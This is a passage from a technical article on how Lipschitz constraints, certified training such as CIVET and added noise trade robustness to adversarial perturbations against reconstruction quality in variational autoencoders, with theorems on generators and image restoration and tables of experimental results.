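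7. Choose among the remaining constants that meet the limit, then measure the chosen model again on new images.

The constants that Barrett and colleagues chose roughly follow this spacing, since 7 is 1.4 times 5 and 10 is 1.43 times 7. At each constant, the designer can take the likelihood from the best of several training runs, as Newhouse and colleagues did when they plotted the lowest loss at each Lipschitz bound. The margin must come from the same run, because combining the best likelihood from one run with the best margin from another would describe a model that doesn't exist.

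With r = 8 and ε = 0.5, a required margin of 0.2 gives

ab ≤ 8 × 0.707 / 0.2 = 28.3

so M can be at most about 5.3. Including the noise term for ‖σ‖ = 0.1 lowers this only to 5.27. The requirement is just compatible with the useful range. A required margin of 0.5 gives ab ≤ 11.3 and an M of at most about 3.4, which is below the range. In the example with 100 pixels, a decoder with this constant could render the pixels only at about 32 and 68 percent brightness when the codes are 4.5 apart.

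These limits use the published decoder constant, which is based on a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the final sigmoid instead of the exact value, ¼. The next table compares them with the limits corrected to use ¼. The corrected limits include noise of ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and use the better of the two probability bounds for a code of ten numbers.

| Required certified margin R | Largest M, published constant | Largest M, exact sigmoid constant |
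|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

Under the published formula, no M in the useful range of 5 to 10 can guarantee a margin of R = 0.5, but with the exact constant, any M up to about 7.4 can. For R = 0.2, the whole range meets the requirement, so the designer can choose the model with the best reconstructions. The correction doesn't change the useful range, because the trained networks are the same and only the provable guarantees improve.

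If the limit is still too low, the designer can decode the mean of the code instead of sampling. The reconstruction is then no longer random, so the factor √(1 − ε) disappears and the limit becomes ab ≤ r/R. With the published decoder constant, this raises the largest M from 5.3 to 6.3 for R = 0.2, and from 3.4 to 4 for R = 0.5. Barrett and colleagues print this result with the inequality reversed and call r/(ab) an upper bound on the margin, but the Lipschitz condition makes it a lower bound.

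Some users need protection only against known attacks, not a guarantee. The limit on ab doesn't apply to them, so they can choose any constant whose estimated margin is large enough. This usually permits a larger M and better reconstructions, since the estimated margins in the experiments were always larger than the certified ones. They should require an estimated margin well above the expected attack budget, to allow for stronger attacks than those used in the search.

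## Is the trade-off mathematically unavoidable?

The trade-off is avoidable for reconstruction alone, because an autoencoder with a long enough code can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still reproduce every input exactly. Theorems do rule out small constants for two related tasks: generating data that fall into well-separated clusters, and restoring degraded images so that the results are both realistic and consistent with the input. The limit on generation also applies to a VAE's reconstructions, but only if its codes fill the Gaussian prior.

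### Generating separated clusters

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. It turns Gaussian noise into an image in one pass, as a VAE's decoder does with codes drawn from the prior. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that both kinds of generator need a large Lipschitz constant to fit data that form well-separated clusters.

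Suppose the data form two clusters a distance D apart, and the generator has Lipschitz constant L. Codes that produce images in different clusters must then be at least D/L apart. Since a Gaussian gives every region positive probability, some of the generator's random codes will fall in the gap between them and produce images that belong to neither cluster.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how rarely this can happen. Among all regions that hold a given share of a Gaussian's probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the least probability just outside its boundary. Salmona and colleagues extended this to the generator's outputs. If a share s of the outputs lies in a set A, the share within a distance t of A is at least

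Φ( t/L + Φ⁻¹(s) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x.

If the data form two equally common clusters 10 apart, and a generator with L = 5 places half its outputs in one of them, then at least Φ(5/5), or 84 percent, of its outputs lie within 5 of that cluster. At least 34 percent of the outputs therefore lie outside the cluster but within 5 of it, where there are no data.

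Corollary 5 of the paper turns this into a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two equal clusters, the distance between the generated and real distributions is at least Φ(D/2L) − ½. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. If each cluster is a single image, the exact limit is Φ(D/L) − ½.

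| Generator's constant L | Corollary 5, clusters 10 apart | Exact limit for two single images 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A generator with a one-number code reaches the exact limit. It maps every negative code to the first image. As the code rises from 0 to D/L, the output moves in a straight line to the second image, and it stays there for larger codes. At L = 10, half of the outputs are the first image, 16 percent are the second, and 34 percent are blends.

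For small errors, the required constant is inversely proportional to the error. Bringing the total variation distance down to 0.01 in this example takes a constant of about 400. An exact match can require far more. For two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres D apart, Corollary 2 gives

L ≥ σ exp( D² / 8σ² )

which is about 268,000 for σ = 1 and D = 10. The bound is weaker when one cluster is rare. If one cluster holds only 10 percent of the data, Corollary 5's bound at L = 5 falls from 0.34 to 0.09, because a generator that ignored the rare cluster would be wrong by only 0.10.

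MNIST may be clustered enough for the theorem to matter. Risse and colleagues found its classes at least 3.03 apart, so any five digit classes are at least that far from the other five. A Lipschitz-VAE built for M = 10 has a decoder constant of at most 2.5 once the final sigmoid is counted correctly. The total variation distance between its samples and real digits would be at least 0.23, and for a model built for M = 5 it would be at least 0.39. However, the 3.03 comes from a finite dataset, and more handwriting would include ambiguous digits that narrow the gap. Total variation is also a strict measure, because a generated image counts as a complete miss even if it differs invisibly from a real one.

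### What happened in trained generators

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 numbers drawn equally from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m. With m = 10, the VAE produced both clusters but also many values between them. The GAN produced few values in between but missed parts of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse. The GAN's generator reached a much larger Lipschitz constant than the VAE's decoder. Both models put about as little probability between the clusters as the theorem allows for their Lipschitz constants.

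Limiting the GAN's Lipschitz constant made the conflict clearer. With spectral normalisation, which held the constant to at most 1, the GAN concentrated on one of the two clusters. When a penalty steered the constant towards 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both clusters but became more prone to mode collapse.

The researchers also made about 10,000 noisy copies of one image of a 3 and one of a 7. Neither the VAE nor the GAN learned to generate them. Both did better on all of MNIST's real 3s and 7s, although the VAE still produced images between the two digits and the GAN produced too little variety. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the real digits are less sharply separated than the noisy copies. If so, how much the theorem matters in practice depends on the data, and they note that nobody knows whether natural images form separate clusters.

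### Why diffusion models seem to escape

A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and removes it in many small steps, using the same network each time. In the same experiments, diffusion models reproduced both clusters with few samples between them, even though their networks had relatively small Lipschitz constants. On the digits, however, they got the proportions wrong.

The theorem still applies to the complete map from noise to image. Salmona and colleagues explain that the complete map probably has a much larger constant than the network, because the model applies the network repeatedly. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, gives the rule for how the stretching accumulates. If neighbouring points can move apart at a relative rate of at most ℓ(t) at time t, their distance grows by a factor of at most

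exp( ∫ ℓ(t) dt )

over the whole process. A rate of 6 over one unit of time allows a factor of about 400, enough to reach a total variation distance of 0.01 in the example above. A smooth network can thus produce a steep generator. For robustness, this gains nothing against an attacker who can alter the starting noise, since the complete map determines how far the image moves.

Stéphanovitch also proves that a map with a finite constant exists for a broad class of data distributions. The data must occupy a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, which rules out two separate clusters. Extreme values must also be rare. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) suggests using lower limits on the stretching rate to identify distributions that such models can't learn efficiently.

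A designer can also change the prior. If the prior consists of two clusters 2 apart, a generator with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can send them to clusters 10 apart and produce nothing in between. The existing remedies that Salmona and colleagues list include learning the prior and discarding samples from regions where the generator is very steep. The limit therefore comes from combining a single Gaussian prior with clustered data.

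### Restoring degraded images realistically

A restoration network receives a degraded image, such as a blurred or low-resolution one, and tries to recover the original. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove a limit for networks that always return the same output for the same input. Their Theorem 4.1 gives

Lip(f) ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

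where f is the network and Lip(f) its Lipschitz constant. W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of pairs: restored images with their degraded inputs, and original images with the same kind of degraded inputs. The positive numbers m₁ and m₂ depend on the task. Reducing W to a quarter doubles the first term, and as W approaches zero the constant must grow without limit.

The theorem applies whenever the degradation loses information. Suppose a blurred image could have come from either of two clearly different faces. Real pairs of sharp and blurred images include both faces with that blurred image, but the network can return only one face for it. The network can imitate this mixture only by returning one face for some blurred images and the other face for nearly identical ones. The more closely it imitates the mixture, the smaller the change in input over which its output must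 switch from one face to the other.

Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 methods that enlarge images fourfold, using 100 test images and three kinds of degradation. Their attack changed each input value by at most 1 of 255 steps, and they measured how many times larger the change in the output was than the change in the input. Methods whose pairs looked more realistic tended to amplify the attack more. The main plots leave out methods far from this trend, though the appendix includes them. The theorem rules out only the combination of very realistic pairs and a small Lipschitz constant, so a method that is both unrealistic and fragile doesn't contradict it.

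A second experiment measured the consequences for a classifier that receives restored images. The researchers reduced 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels and added noise. They restored them with GFPGAN, which aims for realistic faces, and with RRDB, a network they trained only to minimise pixel error. An attack of up to 16 steps per value then pushed the restored faces towards the label "female" or towards old age. Separate classifiers scored the results:

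| Measurement | GFPGAN before | GFPGAN after | RRDB before | RRDB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled female | 63.3% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Average predicted age | 32.3 | 38.8 | 30.0 | 33.9 |

The first attack switched 5.3 percent of RRDB's faces from male to female but 7.5 percent the other way, so the share labelled female fell. For GFPGAN, it switched 9.3 percent from male to female and 0.4 percent the other way. The second attack raised the average predicted age by 3.9 years for RRDB and 6.5 for GFPGAN. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from realism, because there are only two networks and their designs differ. The results do illustrate a practical risk of sensitivity, since GFPGAN's altered faces still looked plausible and a user would have little reason to suspect them.

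Realism by itself doesn't require a large Lipschitz constant. Ohayon and colleagues show this with a single number X that has variance 1, observed with added noise of variance 1. Dividing the observation by √2 gives exactly the same distribution as X, with a constant of only 0.71. But each restored value then comes from just one possible observation, whereas in reality many observations can come from the same X. The theorem applies only when the restored values must also relate realistically to the observations.

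The theorem doesn't apply to an autoencoder as a whole, because the encoder receives the undamaged image. It can apply to the decoder, because decoding is a restoration task in which the code serves as the degraded image. If several images share a code, a smooth decoder can't produce them in the right proportions. It can still return their average, which minimises the squared error but may look blurred. The theorem therefore limits the realism of reconstructions more directly than their accuracy.

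### Accurate reconstruction with a constant of 1

The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, would do better than a published Lipschitz-VAE on both reconstruction and certified robustness. It has a reconstruction error of zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1. As an autoencoder for MNIST, it would need a code of 784 numbers. With r = 8, ε = 0.5 and encoder noise of ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula of Barrett and colleagues would certify a margin of 5.65, compared with the published 0.22 for a Lipschitz-VAE with M = 5.

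However, it is a poor VAE. It doesn't compress anything, and spreading the noise over 784 coordinates leaves each with a standard deviation of 0.0036, so the KL penalty with a unit Gaussian prior would exceed 4,000 per image. Adding more noise reduces this penalty but makes the VAE less accurate, and shortening the code removes detail.

Principal component analysis (PCA) isolates the effect of the code's length. Its encoder keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and its decoder places the result back in the original space. Both steps use orthonormal matrices, so each has a constant of 1. On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues measured these PCA errors on the training images:

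| Numbers in the code | Mean squared error per pixel |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0379 |
| 16 | 0.0273 |
| 32 | 0.0172 |
| 64 | 0.0093 |
| 128 | 0.0043 |

The error falls by a factor of almost nine while the constants stay the same. A reconstruction cannot move further than the attacker's perturbation, whichever length the designer chooses.

Noise and a Gaussian prior don't by themselves create a need for steep networks either. Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance s², and the encoder multiplies each by b and adds noise of variance σ². If the codes fill a unit Gaussian prior, b²s² + σ² = 1. The most accurate decoder multiplies the code by a = bs², which gives

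ab = 1 − σ² and mean squared error = (1 − ab) s²

As the noise shrinks, the error approaches zero and ab rises towards 1 without exceeding it. For data of this shape, the designer has no reason to set both constants near 5.

**Codes of limited length.** In *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020) study the stable manifold width, which is the smallest worst-case error that any encoder and decoder can achieve with a given code length and limited Lipschitz constants. As with certified margins, only the product of the two Lipschitz constants matters.

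Cohen and colleagues compare this width with the error of an n-bit code. Such a code can represent 2ⁿ points, and its best worst-case error is the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls cover all the data. For Euclidean distance, they prove that an encoder and decoder with Lipschitz constants of 2 and a code of 26n numbers can have an error at most three times as large. Moderate constants are therefore enough to come close to the error of an n-bit code if the code of numbers is long.

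Their other main result limits how fast the error of Lipschitz autoencoders can fall as the code gets longer. If it falls at a certain polynomial rate, the error of bit codes must fall at least as fast. Encoders and decoders that only have to be continuous don't have this limit, so they can sometimes do better. These results describe long codes and don't give the loss for a VAE whose code has ten numbers. The guarantee needs 26 numbers even when n = 1. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) adds that Lipschitz maps with the best possible error are generally hard to construct, so training may not find them.

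*Sharp Reconstruction Bounds for Autoencoders Using the Same Forward Map* (Medina and Lam, 2026) proves a formula for the exact limit on reconstruction error in terms of limits on stretching. The formula applies to a special autoencoder that uses one map twice. The map first transfers information from the visible coordinates to hidden ones. The visible coordinates are then set to zero, and the same map has to restore the information to them.

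The formula holds if the numbers of visible and hidden coordinates are equal and odd, with at least three of each, and if the map is smooth, invertible and never mirror-reverses space. If the map stretches every small step by a factor between m and M, the smallest achievable error is

max{ 1 − M(M − m)/2, 0 }

Here the error is the most that the reconstruction's slope differs from the identity map's. With m = 1, the error is 1 at M = 1, 0.625 at M = 1.5, and zero for M ≥ 2.

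Adding one hidden coordinate removes this lower limit on reconstruction error. Medina and Lam tested this on the three spatial coordinates of 798,452 points from a laser scan of a forest. At the smaller of two input scales, models with three hidden coordinates had an average normalised error of 0.185, against a proven minimum of 0.155. With four hidden coordinates, the error fell below 0.000006. The loss described by the theorem therefore comes from the choice of dimensions, and the designer can avoid it without allowing more stretching. The theorem also doesn't cover VAEs, which use separate networks for encoding and decoding.

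### Separated classes and model size

Research on classifiers offers another argument that robustness need not reduce accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues showed that if examples of different classes are at least 2q apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. For two classes, it can compare the input's distances to the nearest examples of each:

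f(x) = ( distance to class A − distance to class B ) / 2q

The sign of f gives the class. Each distance changes by at most as much as the input does, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/q. It also correctly classifies every input less than q from an example. MNIST's smallest gap is 3.03, so this covers perturbations up to about 1.5.

The result proves that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it or that it will handle new images well. It also has limited relevance to autoencoders, because an autoencoder has to preserve the differences between 7s, while a classifier can give every 7 the same output. The separation between classes that helps classification also makes it hard to generate images from a single Gaussian.

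A different explanation for fragile networks is that they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies. Under conditions on the data and the network, they proved that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order

√( nd / p )

for n examples with d dimensions and a network with p parameters. Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, nd is 47 million, while the three networks in a Lipschitz-VAE have about 2 million weights in total.

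That comparison doesn't show that a larger Lipschitz-VAE would avoid the loss in quality. The law gives only an order of magnitude, and real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. More importantly, the law depends on the network memorising random noise in the labels. An autoencoder's target is its own input, and the identity map fits that perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many examples there are.

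*Does Order Matter* (2026) derives a related limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The limit depends on the number of examples, n, through n^(1/d), which grows very slowly when the dimension, d, is high. It is only 1.014 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions. This result also concerns fitting noisy data, so neither result establishes a minimum Lipschitz constant for reconstruction.

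### When the prior forces a reconstruction error

If the codes of real inputs, taken together, have exactly the same distribution as the prior, then their reconstructions have the same distribution as generated samples, and the limit on generation also applies to reconstruction. In that case, if the data are clustered and the decoder is not steep enough, some reconstructions must fall between the clusters, however good the encoder is.

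Salmona and colleagues don't work out the resulting error, but their Corollary 3 makes it possible. It states that among all maps that turn Gaussian noise into a given distribution of single numbers, the one that keeps the numbers in order has the smallest constant. Suppose half the inputs are one image and half are another, 10 apart. The best decoder then moves in a straight line from one image to the other as one coordinate of the code passes through the middle of the prior. The squared error, summed over all pixels and averaged over inputs, is at least:

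| Decoder constant | Smallest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.7 |

A decoder that always returned the average of the two images would have an error of 25. The same minimum errors apply to larger collections if the images split into equal halves separated by a gap of 10 along some direction in pixel space. Unlike the contraction bound, this limit applies at the constants that Barrett and colleagues used, where M = 10 corresponds to a decoder constant of 2.5.

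A model can avoid this error if its codes are scattered outside the prior, as those of the Lipschitz-VAEs are, because the two groups can then move apart and leave the middle of the prior empty. A heavier KL weight pushes the model back towards the limit in the table.

These theorems prove that, with clustered data, a decoder with a small constant can't combine accurate reconstructions with codes that fill a single Gaussian. They don't determine how much reconstruction likelihood a VAE trained in the usual way must lose when its constant is reduced. The loss at constants between 5 and 10 is an experimental result, and a designer can change its size by adjusting the code length, the prior and the division of steepness between encoder and decoder.

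## Do other ways of training robust autoencoders lose less quality?

CIVET, a method for training VAEs, lost less reconstruction quality than a Lipschitz constraint when its inventors, Xu and colleagues, compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It trains a VAE to lower its certified error, a proven limit on its worst-case error under attack. CIVET had the lower clean error, the reconstruction error on unaltered images, at all four settings, and the lower certified error at three. A VAE trained without any defence still had a lower clean error than CIVET. Methods without guarantees seem to lose less quality, but the evidence for their robustness is only as strong as the attacks researchers tested.

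### How CIVET works

A Lipschitz constraint limits a network's steepness everywhere, including at inputs that no user would submit. CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training) limits the reconstruction error only near the training images and leaves the weights and the encoder noise unconstrained. For each training image, it calculates an upper limit on this error that holds for every input in which no pixel differs from the original by more than the attack budget.

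The first step is to bound the encoder's outputs with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lowest and a highest value. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each mean, from μ_lo to μ_hi, and a largest standard deviation, σ_hi.

The second step is to find a box of codes that the model will almost always stay inside, whichever allowed input the attacker chooses. In each coordinate, the algorithm extends the range of means by a length ζ on both sides. Xu and colleagues prove that the Gaussian most likely to fall outside this interval has its centre at one end of the range and the largest standard deviation. The interval therefore holds a probability of at least q for every allowed input if

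Φ( ζ/σ_hi ) − Φ( −(μ_hi − μ_lo + ζ)/σ_hi ) ≥ q

where Φ again gives standard Gaussian probabilities. A binary search finds the smallest suitable ζ. In an example from the paper, the mean lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation between 1 and 2, and q is 0.95. The result is ζ = 3.54, so the interval runs from −3.54 to 4.54.

A code of d numbers stays inside the box only if every coordinate does. The noise in each coordinate is independent, so q has to be the d-th root of the overall probability. For an overall probability of 95 percent and a code of 32 numbers, q is 0.9984. Even if the attacker couldn't move the mean, the interval would have to extend 3.2 standard deviations each way, compared with 2.0 for a single number.

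The third step is to pass the box through the decoder, again with interval arithmetic. This gives a range for every pixel and therefore a limit on the squared error. No code in the box produces an error above the limit, and the code falls inside the box on at least 95 percent of passes, so the error stays within the limit at least that often.

Finally, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower both this limit and the ordinary VAE loss. Xu and colleagues used three boxes, holding 65, 80 and 95 percent of the probability, and weighted the corresponding limits by 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Using only the largest box would overemphasize rare codes. The first 250 batches use only the ordinary loss, and the attack budget then grows from zero over the next 250.

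CIVET's error limit applies to the distance between the reconstruction and the original image, whereas the (r, ε)-robustness of Barrett and colleagues compares one reconstruction with another. A decoder that always returned a grey square would therefore score badly under CIVET's limit. The limit is also local, so the user has to calculate it separately for each image.

### CIVET compared with Lipschitz-VAEs

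For MNIST, Xu and colleagues followed the fully connected design of Barrett and colleagues, with codes of ten numbers. For CIFAR-10, they used convolutional layers and codes of 64 numbers. The Lipschitz-VAEs used GroupSort activations, and the CIVET models used ReLU. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over 10,000 test images, with a required probability of 95 percent. The latent space attack in these tests had no target and pushed the code as far as possible from its original position.

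| Data and budget per pixel | Method | Clean error | Certified error | Latent space attack | Maximum damage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0049 | 0.0253 | 0.0168 | 0.0211 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0230 | 0.0114 | 0.0197 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0064 | 0.0486 | 0.0366 | 0.0409 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0043 | 0.0507 | 0.0412 | 0.0359 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0083 | 0.0105 | 0.0089 | 0.0096 |
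| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0112 | 0.0267 | 0.0178 | 0.0252 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 |

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, CIVET's clean error was 45 percent lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's, and its certified error was 43 percent lower. Its clean error at this budget was even lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's at 2/255.

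On MNIST, CIVET and the Lipschitz-VAE were much closer under attack. At a budget of 0.1, nearly half of CIVET's advantage in certified error came from its lower clean error. At 0.3, the Lipschitz-VAE had a slightly lower certified error (0.0486 against 0.0507), but its clean error was about 50 percent higher than CIVET's.

### Is the comparison fair?

Xu and colleagues used interval arithmetic to certify both kinds of model. This suits CIVET, which trains networks to have tight interval bounds, but it can give loose bounds for orthonormal matrices. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees and back returns it to where it started, but interval arithmetic doubles its width because it encloses the square in a new upright box at each step. The certified error of a Lipschitz-VAE could therefore be much higher than its true worst-case error.

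The attacks show how much this could matter, because the true worst-case error lies between the error under the better attack and the certified error:

| Data and budget | Lipschitz-VAE, worst-case error | CIVET, worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0211 to 0.0253 | 0.0197 to 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0409 to 0.0486 | 0.0412 to 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0096 to 0.0105 | 0.0054 to 0.0055 |
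| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0252 to 0.0267 | 0.0124 to 0.0153 |

The ranges overlap on MNIST, so a more accurate verifier could reverse the order at either budget. They don't overlap on CIFAR-10, so no verifier could put these particular Lipschitz-VAEs ahead.

The tests limited how much an attack could change each pixel, which is the kind of limit CIVET trains for. Lipschitz-VAEs instead bound the effect of a perturbation according to its Euclidean length. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 2.8, and a change of 0.3 gives 8.4. Both are far above even the corrected certified margin of 1.14 at M = 5.

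A Euclidean budget would change the comparison. Turning seven black pixels white makes a perturbation of length 2.6, which is shorter than 2.8, but CIVET's certificate for a budget of 0.1 doesn't cover it because each of those pixels changes by 1. The largest Euclidean budget that the certificate fully covers is 0.1. Xu and colleagues report no results for Euclidean budgets, so it is unknown how CIVET would compare under one.

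The most serious gap is that neither the paper nor its appendix gives the Lipschitz constants of the baseline models or explains how Xu and colleagues chose them. Training a Lipschitz-VAE doesn't involve an attack budget, yet the clean error on MNIST is 0.0049 in the row for one budget and 0.0064 in the row for the other. Xu and colleagues therefore presumably used different constants for the two budgets. A constant that is too small raises the clean error unnecessarily, and one that is too large raises the error under attack. Without a sweep over constants, we can't tell from the table whether a better choice would have narrowed the difference.

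Under-tuned baselines are common in this field. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev), a study of certified training for networks without random sampling, found that researchers often compared algorithms using different training schedules and certification methods, and poorly tuned settings. After systematic tuning, almost every algorithm beat its previously published results.

The baseline design also dates from 2022, and the later networks of Kuang and colleagues reconstruct better at a fixed Lipschitz constant. These networks transform the image with a learned triangular matrix, apply a 1-Lipschitz autoencoder and then reverse the transformation. This could let a Lipschitz-VAE preserve detail in the directions that matter most, but its Euclidean guarantee would depend on the learned matrix.

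The absolute errors in the tables of Xu and colleagues are also safer to compare with each other than with those in other papers. With a code of ten numbers, the Lipschitz-VAE had a clean error of 0.0049 on MNIST, while PCA had an error of 0.0273 with 16 numbers in the tests of Kuang and colleagues. A non-linear network can do much better than PCA, but the two papers may also scale their errors differently.

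### What CIVET costs

Xu and colleagues also compared CIVET with an undefended VAE and with adversarial training, which trains the model to reconstruct images altered by an attack. All three used convolutional layers, and the MNIST models had codes of 32 numbers. The attacked error in this table is the higher of the errors under the two attacks.

| Data and budget | Clean: undefended | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: CIVET | Attacked: undefended | Attacked: adversarial training | Attacked: CIVET |
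|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 | 0.0873 | 0.0102 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.0922 | 0.0386 | 0.0261 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.0216 | 0.0068 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0043 | 0.0062 | 0.0801 | 0.0173 | 0.0124 |

CIVET raised the clean error by 17 to 51 percent, while adversarial training raised it by at most 17 percent. CIVET's increase was greater at the larger budget on each dataset. Under the better attack, CIVET had the lower error at every setting, though adversarial training did better under some individual attacks. The adversarial training may also have been weak. Its attack took ten steps of one tenth of the budget each, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction.

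Some of CIVET's loss in quality comes from the looseness of its bound. Xu and colleagues tested a variant based on SABR, a method for training classifiers. The variant finds a damaging perturbation, then bounds the error only in a small box around it, with a tenth of the original radius. The smaller box gives a more accurate bound, but training no longer covers every allowed input. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the variant lowered the clean error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Certification after training still covered the full budget. Standard CIVET's extra 0.0008 of clean error was therefore not necessary for that level of robustness, though these results are preliminary and come from a single setting.

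CIVET also takes longer to train. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an undefended VAE took 45 minutes, adversarial training 68, a Lipschitz-VAE 73 and CIVET 296. Most of the extra time comes from passing three boxes through the decoder. With only the 95 percent box, CIVET took 86 minutes and had a clean error of 0.0075 and a certified error of 0.0219. Both errors were still lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's, so a designer with little computing time could use this version.

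The wireless system FIRE shows a similar trade-off in a practical task. Xu and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of its radio channel estimates, where higher is better, and allowed perturbations of up to 25 percent of the average signal amplitude. Without an attack, CIVET lowered the ratio from 17.79 to 15.82 decibels, about 57 percent more squared error. Under RAFA, an attack that other researchers had carried out with real radio hardware, the ratio was 15.43 decibels with CIVET and 10.16 without a defence. CIVET also certified a ratio of at least 13.88 decibels.

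RAFA uses one perturbation for all inputs, while CIVET defends against a separate perturbation for each. Xu and colleagues suggest that training against the weaker, single-perturbation attacker could preserve more accuracy. In their FIRE tests, adding boxes or spacing them further apart improved the clean result, but beyond a certain point the certified result fell.

### Adding noise

Increasing the encoder noise is a simpler way to make a VAE smoother. Camuto and Willetts estimated the Lipschitz constants of small fully connected VAEs trained with different amounts of noise. They used a method based on convex optimisation, which gives upper bounds that may be well above the true values. These are the results for the decoder, averaged over three training runs:

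| Training data | Lowest noise tested | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oscillating curve | 17.9 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 137,000 | 120,000 | 75,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,730 | 1,910 | 1,790 |

Noise in the code acts mainly on the decoder. To make the encoder smoother as well, Camuto and Willetts added noise to the input images. On CIFAR-10, input noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the encoder's estimated Lipschitz constant from 850 to 470. That is a lot of noise for images with pixel values between −1 and 1.

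The bounds fell but remained far too large for a useful guarantee. The encoder's bound of 470 times the decoder's 1,910 gives about 900,000 for the whole model, compared with 25 to 100 for the Lipschitz-VAEs of Barrett and colleagues. With a tolerance of r = 8, a bound that large would guarantee protection only against perturbations smaller than 0.00001. The theory doesn't set an upper limit either.

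In an attack on 25 CIFAR-10 images, models trained with more noise lost less likelihood. However, the results varied so much between images that the ranges for different noise levels overlapped, as Camuto and Willetts acknowledge.

The loss in quality is easier to calculate. If the distribution of all the codes matches a unit Gaussian prior, each coordinate can carry at most log₂(1/σ) bits of information about the image. That is 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1, 1 bit at σ = 0.5 and none at σ = 1. A model with more noise has to discard detail, spread its codes beyond the prior or use a longer code.

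Designers of image generators use a related method for a different purpose. The generator's codes are never perfect, so they train the decoder on codes with added noise to make it tolerate small errors. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on autoencoders whose encoder is an existing vision network. It measures quality with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Increasing the noise consistently improved the FID of generated images but slightly worsened that of reconstructions. With the weakest encoder, noise lowered the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38.

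Work from 2026 has continued in this direction:

- *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes decoders that became more sensitive to changes in the code as its length increased. The remedy was to fine-tune the decoder with random noise and add controlled noise to generated codes.
- *RoAR-VAE* (2026) presents an autoencoder that learns to recover the clean image, and the features a vision network extracts from it, from corrupted codes. With only the feature objective, an image generator trained on its codes for 32,000 steps scored 60.9 on a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 47.6 for an ordinary VAE.

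These methods make the decoder less sensitive to random errors in the code. They don't limit how steep the encoder is, and if it is steep, an attacker who alters the input can change the code much more, and more harmfully, than random errors do. The results therefore show that these methods make the decoder smoother with a small loss of reconstruction quality, but they aren't evidence of robustness to attack.

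### Adversarial training that seems to improve quality

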